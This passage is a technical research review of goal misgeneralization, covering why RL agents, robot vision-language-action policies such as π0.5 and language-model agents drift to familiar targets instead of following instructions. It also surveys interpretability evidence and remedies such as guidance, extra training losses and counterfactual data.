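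The causes can also be hard to separate within a single task. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes an agent trained on the video game Heist. The agent has to collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open the locks between it and a gem. When the researcher removed the locks and put the keys and the gem in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze, so that the agent could go straight to any of them, it still took the blue key first 93% of the time.

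The agent's preference for the blue key fits the required order, in which blue came first. Blue was probably also the most common key, since levels with fewer keys would still start with it, but frequency alone is unlikely to explain the preference, because every level has a gem and the agent rarely went there first. The preference was also easy to redirect. Adding the same number to every activation in one layer made the agent take the green key first in up to 94% of trials, without destroying its ability to navigate. These results come from one game and mostly from one saved version of the network.

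### A preference that came from a colour channel

People may not easily see what makes an object salient to a network. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent generally went for the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* investigated this result by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze.

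The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. A general preference for either yellow or lines would have led agents to favour the same shape in both tests.

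The explanation lies in the format of the images, which the agents receive as three grids of numbers, or channels, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line shows up in both of those channels. An agent can learn to find the line using either channel and earn the same reward.

The channel an agent relies on affects which object it chooses once the colours change. Against a black background, a yellow gem is visible in the red channel but a green line is not, so an agent that relies on that channel will go to the gem. An agent that relies on the green channel can see both objects, and it may choose the line because it looks the same in that channel as the yellow line did in training.

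To test this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and let them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Agents that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56), as they should if they relied on the green channel.

That leaves a lot unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well. In another experiment, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well, so a test of a handful of training runs would probably have missed it.

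These differences between seeds also matter for Brown and Young's results, since they trained each agent only once. Their averages cover many agents, so they are probably fairly reliable. But the preferences of a single agent, such as the one that favoured red over diamonds, could change if Brown and Young retrained it with another seed.

### When an input can specify only some goals

*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, by Dorn, Alex and Krueger, studies a setting closer to that of goal-conditioned agents. The researchers used a simple environment in which an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain why an agent chose one over another.

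One hypothesis, called implicit goal conditioning, is that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues, much as an explicit goal input would. The agent's favourite goal would then change with its surroundings, rather than staying the same everywhere as it would under a stable ranking of goals.

The evidence for this is limited. The work appeared at the NeurIPS 2023 workshop *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, which asked for final reports of four pages or fewer. A mixture of goals also doesn't show that the agents overrode their input, because they may have been filling in what the input left unspecified.

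Still, the idea suggests another way to read Brown and Young's scores, which average over 100 runs for each pair of objects. An agent that takes the cross in 73 of those runs might have a 73% chance of doing so in any maze, or it might almost always take the cross in some layouts and almost never in others. Either would produce the same score. Running each agent many times in the same maze, then changing one feature of the layout at a time, would show which explanation is right.

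## Where the instruction loses its influence inside the network

π0.5 splits its instruction into tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes, and turns patches of the camera images into tokens as well. Each token is a long list of numbers, called activations, which the 18 layers of the vision-language model update in turn. Through a mechanism called attention, tokens draw information from one another, so an image token can pick up something from the word "ketchup". The action expert, which also has 18 layers, draws on these tokens as it plans a movement.

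The request could get lost anywhere along this path.

### Reading the request from the network

Jiang and colleagues used linear probes to look for the requested object inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took the ten LIBERO-Object scenes and requested six objects in each, which gave 60 combinations. Six real-robot scenes gave another 36. For each layer, they did the following:

1. Run the model on each combination and average the activations of the instruction's tokens.
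2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the requested object from this average.
3. Test the formula on combinations left out of the fitting.

The probes identified the requested object from the instruction tokens almost perfectly, although both models usually reached for a different one. A second set of probes identified the scene from the same tokens with similar accuracy. All six real-robot scenes shared the same six requests, so the scene information in the tokens there must have come from the images.

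The result for requested objects is weaker than it looks because the instructions differed only in the object's name, and the probes read the tokens that contained it. The probes were just as accurate before fine-tuning. A probe could therefore succeed by recognizing the word "milk", even if the network had never connected that word to the carton on the table. Jiang and colleagues note that high accuracy doesn't show that the policy uses the information or links the name to the right object.

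Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found a similar gap in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. Their probes distinguished types of prompt, such as correct, empty and negated ones, with over 99% accuracy in all five VLAs they studied. But when they told π0.5 "do not" followed by the task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials.

### A new instruction changes the planned movement

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the instruction affects the movement while the network is still computing it. They recorded one successful attempt by each of their four models. At every point where the model had planned new movements, they reran the planning with a different instruction, keeping the images, the robot's state and the random noise the same. They then applied the model's own output step to the activations at each layer, which gave a provisional movement â. The effect of the new instruction is the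 mean squared difference over the n numbers that describe the movement:

D = (1/n) Σ (â_new − â_original)²

In all four models, a random sentence generally changed the provisional movement most, followed by the name of another object in the scene. The name of an absent object changed it least.

The instruction clearly reaches the action side of these networks. But D measures only the size of the change, so it gives the same score to a shift towards the milk and an equally large shift in a useless direction. The results also come from a single attempt per model.

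*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) found a similar pattern using activation patching, which copies activations from a run with one input into a run with another to see how the output changes. Rewording the instruction abstractly or naming an absent object had relatively little effect on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Empty instructions had a strong effect, and directional words had an even stronger one. A strong effect doesn't guarantee the right movement, though, as the three-cup experiment showed.

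### How the words reach the arm

To find out how much the instruction contributes to the movement, Jiang and colleagues measured what each action token i receives from each source token j:

e_ij = Σ A_ij · v_j W

s_ij = ‖e_ij‖ / Σ_j′ ‖e_ij′‖

A_ij is the attention that the action token gives to the source token, and v_j W is the information that the source token passes on. The first sum runs over all layers and all attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. The share s_ij is the size of one token's contribution divided by the total for all source tokens. Adding up the shares of the instruction's tokens gives these results, where RoboTwin 2.0 is a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for a two-armed robot:

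| Setting | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 25.6–27.9% | 18.5–23.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | About 1.7% | About 12% |
| Real robot | 9.7% | 13.5% |

Jiang and colleagues describe these contributions as weak, which is fair for 1.7%, but a quarter of the total is a lot for a short sentence when there are far more image tokens. The share is also a poor guide to how much the instruction affects success. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success by about a third on both LIBERO Object and RoboTwin's standard setting, although the instruction's share was about 15 times higher on LIBERO.

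The likely reason is that the measure misses an indirect route. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, looked for such routes with attention knockouts, which stop one group of tokens from drawing information from another. They ran 200 trials of π0.5 on each LIBERO suite for each knockout:

| What they blocked | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
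| Actions reading the instruction | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 39.0% |
| Exchange between instruction and images | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| Both of the above | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% | 71.5% |
| Actions reading the images | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Goal suite is the most informative because the robot needs the instruction to succeed there. Success stayed at 96.5% when the action expert couldn't read the instruction tokens. When the instruction and image tokens couldn't exchange information, success fell to 11.5%, which is about chance. The instruction therefore seems to affect π0.5's actions mainly by changing the image tokens, which the action expert then reads.

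The Goal results suggest that relying on the path from images to actions does not limit the role of language in π0.5, as Shi and colleagues conclude it does, because that path evidently carries the instruction too. Jiang and colleagues' measure would count this indirect influence of the instruction as a visual contribution, so their 26–28% covers only a direct route that π0.5 does not need on three of the four suites.

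*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) supports this account. Using activation patching, it found that π0.5 stores spatial information about the task at image tokens as well as text tokens, and that the action expert is influenced through a narrow band of middle-to-late layers. By contrast, MolmoAct2 builds this information at text positions after the instruction, and Shi and colleagues found that OpenVLA failed every trial when its action tokens couldn't attend to the text.

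Knockouts can also cause failures themselves. On the Long suite, blocking the exchange between instruction and images reduced success to 0%, but also blocking the actions' access to the instruction brought it back up to 71.5%. The second block can't have given the robot new information, so the first probably left instruction activations that disrupted its movement. Shi and colleagues caution that a knockout shows only whether a path is necessary under that intervention.

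### Fine-tuning organizes the instruction around the scene

Jiang and colleagues compared π0.5's instruction tokens before and after fine-tuning, using UMAP, a method that draws complex data as a flat map with similar items close together. Before fine-tuning, requests for the same object clustered together at all four layers shown. Afterwards, requests still clustered by object at layer 1, but mostly by scene at layers 6 and 13. At layer 18 they were more scattered, with some grouping by object.

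To quantify this, they used a factorization method that describes every set of activations as a mixture of the same 12 components. They then calculated how much of the variation in each component only the scene or only the requested object could explain:

U_scene = R²(scene and object) − R²(object)

U_object = R²(scene and object) − R²(scene)

R² is the share of variation that the listed factors explain. Shi and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, U_scene rose and U_object fell for all 12 components at every layer they analysed from the second onwards. They also found that training changed π0.5's representations of text more than those of images.

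This is compatible with the near-perfect probe results, because a probe can detect an object's name even if the name accounts for very little of the overall variation. The factorization shows which factor accounts for the most variation.

A shift towards the scene may be harmless, though. To fetch the milk, a network has to combine the word "milk" with the carton's position in the scene, which would also make its activations differ between scenes. Repeating the analysis on a policy that had practised many tasks in each scene, and that followed swapped instructions, would help distinguish this useful combination from defaulting to a frequent training goal.

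Jiang and colleagues also show one example of attention going to the wrong object. When they changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the tokens for the requested object still attended mainly to the tomato sauce, and π0.5 picked up the tomato sauce. The model may have defaulted to the usual target, or it may have misread the request because both names contain "sauce". They don't claim that the attention caused this error, or that the shift towards the scene caused the failures in general.

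### Writing a goal into the network

Grant and colleagues tested whether the network's representation of a goal can control the arm. They replaced π0.5's instructions on the Goal suite with meaningless filler of the same length, then edited the activations at the instruction's positions in one layer of the vision-language model. Their simplest edit added one direction, calculated from the average difference between activations under the true instruction and under the filler.

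| Instruction and edit | Chosen task completed, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| True instruction, no edit | 139 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 |
| Filler, with activations copied from the true instruction | 137 |
| Filler, with the goal's direction added | 113 |
| Filler, with a random direction of the same size | 6 |
| Filler, with another task's edit | 2 |

The single direction was enough for π0.5 to complete the chosen task in most trials. It worked at layer 2 and also had an effect at layer 5, but an initial pilot at layers 9 and 13 had failed. Grant and colleagues conclude that the network reads the instruction in its early layers. Together with the knockouts, these results suggest that the goal information has largely moved into the image tokens by layer 9. A probe that finds the object's name in the instruction tokens at later layers may therefore be detecting information that no longer affects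 the movement.

Edits of this kind also worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. In GR00T, an edit that differed at each word's position produced the chosen task in 93 of 100 trials, but averaging the edit over positions reduced this to 24. Jiang and colleagues averaged over positions before fitting their probes, so a probe can succeed on a summary that the policy might not be able to use well.

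These edits are good causal evidence that a represented goal can direct the arm. But each edit replaced a meaningless instruction with a goal the policy could already carry out in that scene. Grant and colleagues did not test whether an edit could override a competing instruction.

To look for the goal in smaller parts of the activations, the researchers trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders, which re-describe activations using a few active features from a much larger set. Switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model, so the models seem to spread most concepts over several features. A direction built from 32 features at layer 5 let π0.5 complete the chosen task in 64 of 150 trials, compared with 74 for the full direction at that layer.

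In another experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded activations from the last two layers of π0.5's action expert during one task, then substituted them at every step while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. The robot's movements were closer to the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated trials, and it completed the instructed task in only 2.6%. Random activations of the same size produced roughly chance-level results.

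The effect also appeared in a real robot arm. Given activations recorded during one task, the arm did that task instead of the instructed one in all 26 trials. With the two tasks reversed, it did so in 18 of 26. When the researchers moved the recorded task's object by 10–15 cm, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

Grant and colleagues infer that fine-tuned VLAs learn movements tied to fixed coordinates. The injection can't establish this by itself. It replaces activations just before the network outputs a movement, so the current image has little chance to affect the result. Without the injection, the same arm went to the object's new position. The experiment shows that the expert's last layers largely determine the movement, but not that they ignore the scene when the policy runs normally.

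The effect was also much weaker in some models, at 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. For GR00T, it fell to 6.7% when the comparison used gripper velocity instead of the model's action outputs.

### When during a task the words matter

The instruction's influence also varies from step to step during an attempt. Dong, Han and colleagues studied this in *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) by translating LIBERO's instructions into nine languages. Average success for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT fell from about 97% in English to 51–65%. On the Goal suite, it fell to 6–17%. Some translations made little difference where the scene identified the task. With French instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97.6% of trials on the Object suite.

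To find the steps where language matters most, Dong and colleagues calculated a ratio at each step t of English attempts:

r_t = (average gradient for language tokens) / (average gradient for image tokens)

The gradient measures how much a tiny change to a token would change the action. A translation tended to change the network's activations most at steps with a high ratio, and these steps clustered in particular parts of a task.

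Dong and colleagues also examined 100 failures and recorded the stage at which each attempt first went irrecoverably wrong. This happened while the arm was moving to the target in 53 cases and during the grasp in 18. This suggests that the instruction matters most while the robot is choosing where to go. However, counting only the first irrecoverable error favours early stages, because an attempt that fails when the arm reaches for the wrong object can't also be counted as a failure to place the right one.

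Correcting the activations during an attempt raised π0.5's average success in the nine languages from 55–61% to 80–82%. At steps that looked sensitive to language, the correction shifted the activations towards those from the most similar steps of English training examples. Correcting the same number of random steps gave only 64–68%, while correcting every step gave 79–82%, so selecting steps was barely better than correcting all of them.

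The gains also don't prove that the correction restored the meaning of the words. In a scene with only one training task, the most similar English steps probably come from that task. The correction could therefore work by strengthening the agent's tendency to do that task, which would look like success because the translated instruction specifies the same task.

### A goal that the network may never have represented

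The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun may have had a more basic problem. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent of this kind and let it hand over individual steps to an expert. They trained two helper policies to decide when to call the expert, one using the game's image and the other using only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer.

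| What the helper saw | Called the expert, coin present | Called the expert, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The game's image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that saw the image consistently called the expert when the coin appeared. The other helper tended to call the expert near ledges, where the coin often was, even when it wasn't there. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. This is plausible, because the agent never needed to recognize the coin to collect it in training.

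The evidence is indirect, though. Calling for help near ledges worked well, so the helper may have gained little from using weak information about the coin. The coin also had some influence on Langosco and colleagues' agents. Training a probe for the coin at every layer would be a more direct test.

### Ignored, misread or overridden

The studies support these three explanations for drift to different degrees:

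| Study | Explanation it fits best | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Overridden | The probes may detect only the object's name, so the model could still be misreading the request |
| Grant and colleagues | Overridden when the scene suggests a task | Whether a goal written into the network could beat a competing one |
| Shi and colleagues | Misread or overridden; π0.5 clearly uses the instruction on the Goal suite | Whether the image tokens mark the requested object or the usual one after an instruction swap |
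| Dong and colleagues | Misread, mostly while choosing a target | Whether familiar English words fail in the same way as translations |
| Trinh and colleagues | Never represented, so the agent could not use it | Whether earlier layers represent the coin |

In π0.5, the instruction most likely loses its influence where the network combines it with the image. The network has the object's name, but the action expert depends on the image tokens, and in a scene with one familiar task those tokens may still point to the usual object. When the arm fails to follow a swapped instruction, researchers could test this by editing only the image tokens to mark the requested object. If the arm then went to that object, the instruction must have lost its influence before it reached the action expert; if it still went to the usual object, the problem would lie in the action expert itself.

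## Changes that give the instruction back its influence

Trying a remedy for default targets also helps show what the policy had already learned. If a small change makes a robot fetch the requested object without new demonstrations, the robot must already have had the necessary movements and some link between the words and the object. If only new demonstrations help, the robot may have lacked one of these.

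### Strengthening a signal inside the network

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, edited the image tokens of OpenWAM, a world-action model, so that they marked the requested object more strongly. They assume that an object's tokens can carry two marks on top of its appearance v. The object that the model usually goes for carries a prior mark P, and the object that the instruction names carries an instruction mark I. If B is the usual object and A is another one, the activations are:

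| Instruction | Tokens of A | Tokens of B |
|---|---|---|
| Names A | v_A + I | v_B + P |
| Names B | v_A | v_B + P + I |

Subtracting B's column from A's gives one result for each instruction. The two results differ by exactly 2I, so halving the difference isolates the instruction mark. P stays with B under both instructions, so this method can't separate P from the difference in appearance.

Amplifying I on the requested object raised OpenWAM's success rate from 3.8% to 53.0% on a subset of LIBERO-CF, the benchmark with swapped instructions. The gripper touched the requested object in 80.0% of trials, up from 7.0%. Moving the component that contains P onto the requested object worked about as well, and neither edit involved retraining.

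The researchers had to know where the requested object was to edit its tokens, but they calculated *I* from the network's own activations. If the network had never connected the word to the object, *I* would have been close to zero or meaningless, and amplifying it shouldn't have helped. So the instruction seems to lose its influence at the image tokens in OpenWAM, though OpenWAM feeds words into those tokens differently from how π0.5 does.

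Ji and colleagues also trained probes to tell whether a single image token belonged to the requested object or to another candidate. The probes averaged 51.5% accuracy across the network, barely better than guessing. A probe can therefore easily read an object's name from the instruction's tokens even when the image tokens barely indicate which object was requested. After the model was trained further on demonstrations that paired the same starting image with different instructions, probe accuracy rose to 77.5%, and the model's success rate in held-out scenes rose from 11.05% to 47.76%.

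### Counterfactual action guidance

Fang and colleagues developed a remedy that works on the policy's output, so it doesn't need to know where anything is. It has four steps:

1. Predict the next chunk of movements from the scene and the instruction. Call this a_cond.
2. Predict it again from the scene alone. Call this a_uncond.
3. Subtract the second prediction from the first to estimate what the instruction contributed.
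4. Carry out a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond).

Setting ω to 1 gives the policy's normal output, and larger values exaggerate the instruction's effect. The training-free version computes a_uncond by running the same policy with an empty instruction. The other version computes it with a separate vision-only model trained on the same demonstrations without their instructions.

The cup-and-bowl example shows why this might work. The scene favoured the cup by 19:1 and the word "bowl" favoured the bowl by 10:1, so the network chose the bowl about 34% of the time. If guidance acted on probabilities, it would raise the word's evidence to the power ω. With ω = 2, the 10:1 would become 100:1, and the network would choose the bowl 84% of the time. With ω = 1.5, the value Fang and colleagues used for π0.5, it would choose the bowl 62% of the time. No value of ω would help if the word supplied no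 evidence, and guidance would make the cup even more likely if the network had misread "bowl" as "cup".

The real method is cruder, though, because it extrapolates movements. Suppose the cup is 10 cm to the right of the gripper and the bowl is 10 cm to the left. The vision-only prediction is 10 cm to the right, and adding the instruction changes it to 2 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the gripper moves 2 cm to the left. With ω = 2.5 it reaches the bowl, and with ω = 3 it overshoots by 4 cm. Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance made the robots clumsier.

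These are their averages on LIBERO-CF:

| Model | Touched requested object: normal / training-free / separate model | Completed instructed task: normal / training-free / separate model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% / 5.8% / 11.3% | 0.4% / 0.9% / 2.1% |
| π0 | 28.8% / 31.9% / 37.3% | 9.6% / 9.6% / 10.4% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% / 40.5% / 46.3% | 13.2% / 16.8% / 21.7% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% / 39.7% / 41.0% | 13.8% / 19.5% / 17.1% |

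π0.5 improved the most but still failed in almost four out of five trials. With the separate model, it touched the old training object in 52.2% of trials and completed the old task in 36.2%, so it still did the wrong task more often than the right one. Guidance was evidently better at disrupting the default than at producing the requested behaviour, since it cut completions of the old task by 24.7 points but raised success on the new one by only 8.5 points.

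Results on the real robot were similarly uneven. When asked for the left or right white cup, π0.5 reached for the correct one in seven of 20 trials with guidance, compared with five without. When told to put a cup on a plate or in a basket, it succeeded in 13 of 20 trials with guidance, up from four. Without guidance, it had already headed for the right destination in 17 of 20 trials, so guidance mainly helped it finish the task. With guidance, the robot also broke off a practised sequence more often. When asked for only the apple, it stopped after the apple in seven of ten trials, up from two.

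The idea comes from image generators, where it is called classifier-free guidance. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, applied it to an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. They had built the agent on a model pretrained on 70,000 hours of gameplay, and it often ignored its goal and did what that pretraining made likely. Their formula combines the scores, or logits, that the network gives to each possible keyboard and mouse action:

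logits = (1 + λ) · logits with goal − λ · logits without goal

Here 1 + λ corresponds to ω. Since logits are log-probabilities up to a constant, this is the version of guidance in the cup-and-bowl example. The agent did best with λ between about 5 and 7, a far heavier weight than π0.5 could use. At those values it collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did without guidance.

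Lifshitz and colleagues hid the goal from their Minecraft agent in 10% of its training so that it could also make predictions without one. When Fang and colleagues randomly dropped instructions while fine-tuning π0.5, the result was much worse than using no guidance. On one suite, the share of trials in which it touched the requested object fell from 39.3% to 9.5%. One likely reason is the difference in training data. The Minecraft agent trained on relabelled goals, and similar scenes in the game can lead to many different outcomes. In most LIBERO scenes the task is obvious without the instruction, so hiding it may have given π0.5 more practice at acting without it.

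### Changing what training rewards

In *LangForce*, Lian and colleagues build a similar comparison into training. They add 64 extra tokens, called latent action queries, and let only these pass information to the action expert. Each token in the language model can draw only on the tokens before it, so the order of the input controls what the queries can use:

- The vision-only branch receives the image, then the queries, then the instruction.
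- The full branch receives the image, then the instruction, then the queries.

The two branches share one vision-language model, and both learn to predict the operator's movements. The total loss is

L = 0.7 L_full + 0.3 L_vision − 0.1 L_LLR

where L_LLR = log p(ℓ | v, H) − log p(ℓ | v), and H stands for the activations of the queries in the vision-only branch. L_LLR measures how much the queries help the model predict the instruction, beyond what the image already reveals. Lian and colleagues want this term to favour movements that depend on the instruction. They also stop L_vision from adjusting the shared model, so that it doesn't learn the visual shortcut. Only the full branch runs at test time.

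The argument for L_LLR doesn't explain why the method would help, though it may well help. In the vision-only branch, the queries can't draw on the instruction, so H can't contain anything about the instruction that isn't already in the image. The term could make the scene's clues easier to use, but its purpose is to reduce reliance on them.

LangForce raised average success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the queries without the new loss gave 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the two-branch training. But SimplerEnv mostly measures general success. In its four tasks, which include putting a carrot on a plate and an eggplant in a basket, the robot always gets the instruction that belongs to the scene, so a model can improve by grasping more reliably or coping better with unfamiliar images.

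The RoboCasa results illustrate this concern. LangForce scored 72% on putting a bottle in a cabinet, 26 points above the ordinary model. Better use of instructions can hardly explain that gain, because the model trained without instructions had done almost as well. On moving an object from a plate to a bowl, where instructions had helped a lot, LangForce scored six points below the ordinary model.

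A real-robot test with four vegetables is more relevant. Lian and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each vegetable in the same scene, so the robot could not identify the target without the instruction. LangForce completed 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary model. However, the four vegetables were equally common in training, so the test did not show whether the robot would follow the instruction over a more frequent target.

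Ji and colleagues tested a different training loss. They paired recorded scenes with alternative instructions, marked the area of the image that each requested object covered, and trained the model to predict that area from its image tokens. They added no new movements. Before testing, they removed the part of the model that made the prediction. OpenWAM's success rate on LIBERO-CF rose from 5.1% to 65.1%, and the share of trials in which it touched the requested object rose from 14.4% to 90.3%.

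The instruction mark I kept roughly the same direction after this training but became larger, so the loss seems to have strengthened a link that the model already had. Since nobody showed the robot how to carry out the alternative instructions, it must already have been able to make most of the necessary movements. In about a quarter of trials it touched the right object but didn't finish the task, which looks more like a lack of skill than a failure to follow the instruction.

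### Data in which the words matter

The most direct remedy is to give the network several instructions for the same scene, each with its own movement. Collecting such demonstrations is expensive, so Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generate them from existing recordings:

1. Divide each recording into short stretches of behaviour, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. At the start of a stretch, show the image to a vision-language model and ask what else the robot could have been told to do there. The model also names the short command that would begin the new task.
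3. Turn that command into movements with a simple policy that has learned such commands from the recordings.
4. Add the image, the new instruction and the new movements to the training data.

For example, a recording of a robot driving straight down a walkway might gain the instruction "turn right at the orange table" and a matching turn. If c is the short command, Glossop and colleagues show that

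I(ℓ; a | v) ≥ H(c | v) − H(c | ℓ, v)

The left side is how much a policy loses by ignoring its instruction. If an image appears equally often with instructions that require a left turn and instructions that require a right turn, and each instruction determines the turn, the right side is one bit. This bound guarantees a minimum training reward for using the words, whereas the earlier one limited how large that reward could be.

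Human judges accepted only about 70% of the generated instructions, and some of the generated movements would probably have ended in a collision, but training on them still helped. Across 27 navigation tasks, the robot trained with them succeeded in 68 of 135 trials, compared with 23 for the same model trained only on the original behaviour. (The paper's text gives a gain of 27%, but these success rates differ by 33 percentage points.) The model trained only on the original behaviour succeeded every time at passing to the left and to the right of a pillar, so it can't have been ignoring its instructions completely.

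Glossop and colleagues also tested a robot arm on six tasks, with and without distractor objects on the table. Without distractors, the two models performed similarly, with 35 and 32 successes out of 60. With distractors, the model trained on the new data succeeded 32 times and the ordinary model 19 times. We would expect this if the new data taught the arm to use its instructions, because the distractors kept the scene from revealing the task. With only ten trials per task, though, these counts could be quite noisy.

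Some policies need the opposite kind of data. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, the instruction strongly influenced the policy but often triggered a memorized movement that no longer suited the scene, so giving the words more weight wouldn't help. Pairing the same instruction with different layouts that required different movements raised π0.5's average success from 36% to 59% when two objects had swapped places. On a real robot, success with objects in new positions rose from three of 40 trials to 35 of 40, with no increase in the number of demonstrations.

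The paired scenes have to look different to the network. When the researchers mirrored scenes from front to back, the correct movement changed but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

A network can also learn to ignore an input that isn't in words. In *World Models as Native Latent Action Models*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a world model, a network that generates video of how a scene will unfold, to recreate a clip from its first frame and a compact code for the motion. But the pretrained model could already generate a plausible future from the first frame, so it learned to ignore the code.

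The fix was to train on pairs of clips with the same first frame but different motion, such as a clip and a copy that stays still. Both clips also received the same random noise, so only the code could account for the difference. In one example, the original clip shows a robot arm grasping a tissue. After 2,000 training steps without pairs, the model moved the arm to a cup instead, even when the code specified no motion. With pairs, the arm stayed still when it should, but still moved to the cup when it should have moved to the tissue. By 13,000 steps, both videos matched their codes. This is only one example, and the comparison without pairs stops at 2,000 steps.

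Making the goal necessary doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to use it. In *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained Minecraft agents to collect logs and hunt sheep. The agents did well when each task had its own landscape, but much worse when both took place on the same grassy plain. In response, they changed the network so that the goal adjusts its visual features at several layers. For self-driving cars, *Language2Drive* (2026) recommends training data in which language is necessary, such as instructions to pass or follow the same car, but cautions that reinforcement learning alone doesn't ensure better control by language.

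### What each remedy implies about the failure

The scores come from different models and tests, so ranking the remedies by score would be unfair. Asking what each remedy could have fixed is more useful.

| Remedy | What it changes | What its partial success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified instruction mark (Ji and colleagues) | Activations at test time | The model had linked the word to the object, but too weakly |
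| Guidance (Fang and colleagues) | Movements at test time | The instruction sometimes pushed the arm the right way, but not far enough |
| LangForce (Lian and colleagues) | Training loss | Unclear, because better general skill could explain much of the gain |
| Predicting the object's area (Ji and colleagues) | Training loss and image labels | Most of the movements were there, and the choice of object was the main problem |
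| CAST (Glossop and colleagues) | Training data | The robot could make the short movements, but hadn't learned which words called for them |
| Same instruction, new layouts (*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*) | Training data | The policy hadn't learned how the movement should depend on the scene |

An agent can therefore need new data even when it already has the skill. The short movements in CAST come from a policy trained on the same recordings, so the new data mainly adds the connection between instructions and movements.

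Fang and colleagues directly compared guidance with extra data. They gave π0.5 zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task and 20 of each usual task. They tested four alternatives: taking the left cup, taking the right cup, putting a cup on a plate, and putting it in a basket.

| Demonstrations of each alternative | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
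| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations did more than guidance alone, and the combination worked best. Without demonstrations, the robot succeeded on only one of the four tasks, the plate task, even with guidance. Fang and colleagues note that guidance can't create a skill that the policy lacks. A missing skill is a less convincing explanation for the cup failures, since picking up the left cup takes almost the same movement as picking up the middle one. The two demonstrations may mostly have taught the robot what "left" referred to in that scene.

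These remedies also address only whether the agent does the right task, which is one part of following instructions. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tested whether robots use instructions about how to carry out a task, such as corrections to a movement. Current models didn't use them reliably, including models designed to follow task instructions more robustly. The researchers suspect that training teaches these models to treat language mainly as a label for the task.

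## Language-model agents and the pull of familiar tasks

Many of the robots that went to their default target had seen each scene with only one instruction. Large language models train on a huge range of text and then on many kinds of requests, so they get far more practice at using the words to decide what to do. An agent that uses such a model to choose its actions by writing text should be much less likely to do the usual task when the user asked for a different one.

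That seems to be right on the whole, but researchers have found several kinds of weaker pull. An agent can drift towards a goal that was frequent in training, as the robot arms did. It can keep the right goal but take a step that was often useful in training. It can also continue a pattern in the text it has just read or written, whatever its training data contained. These are harder to tell apart in language models than in robots, because researchers can rarely count how often a goal appeared in a language model's training.

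### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, in grid mazes. The model received the whole maze as text, with one symbol per cell, and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. Mirroring or rotating the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance. It showed no bias towards any corner, unlike the agents that had learned to look for cheese in the top right.

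The researchers then added a key to the maze. In some mazes the agent needed it to open a door, and in others it had no use at all. They ran about 100 trials of each kind:

| Maze | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| A key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | – |

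In the maze with a key but no door, 97.2% of the agent's moves were optimal. Of the rest, 75% took it closer to the key. These were about one in fifty of all its moves, so the pull was small. The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random suboptimal move would have brought the agent closer to the key.

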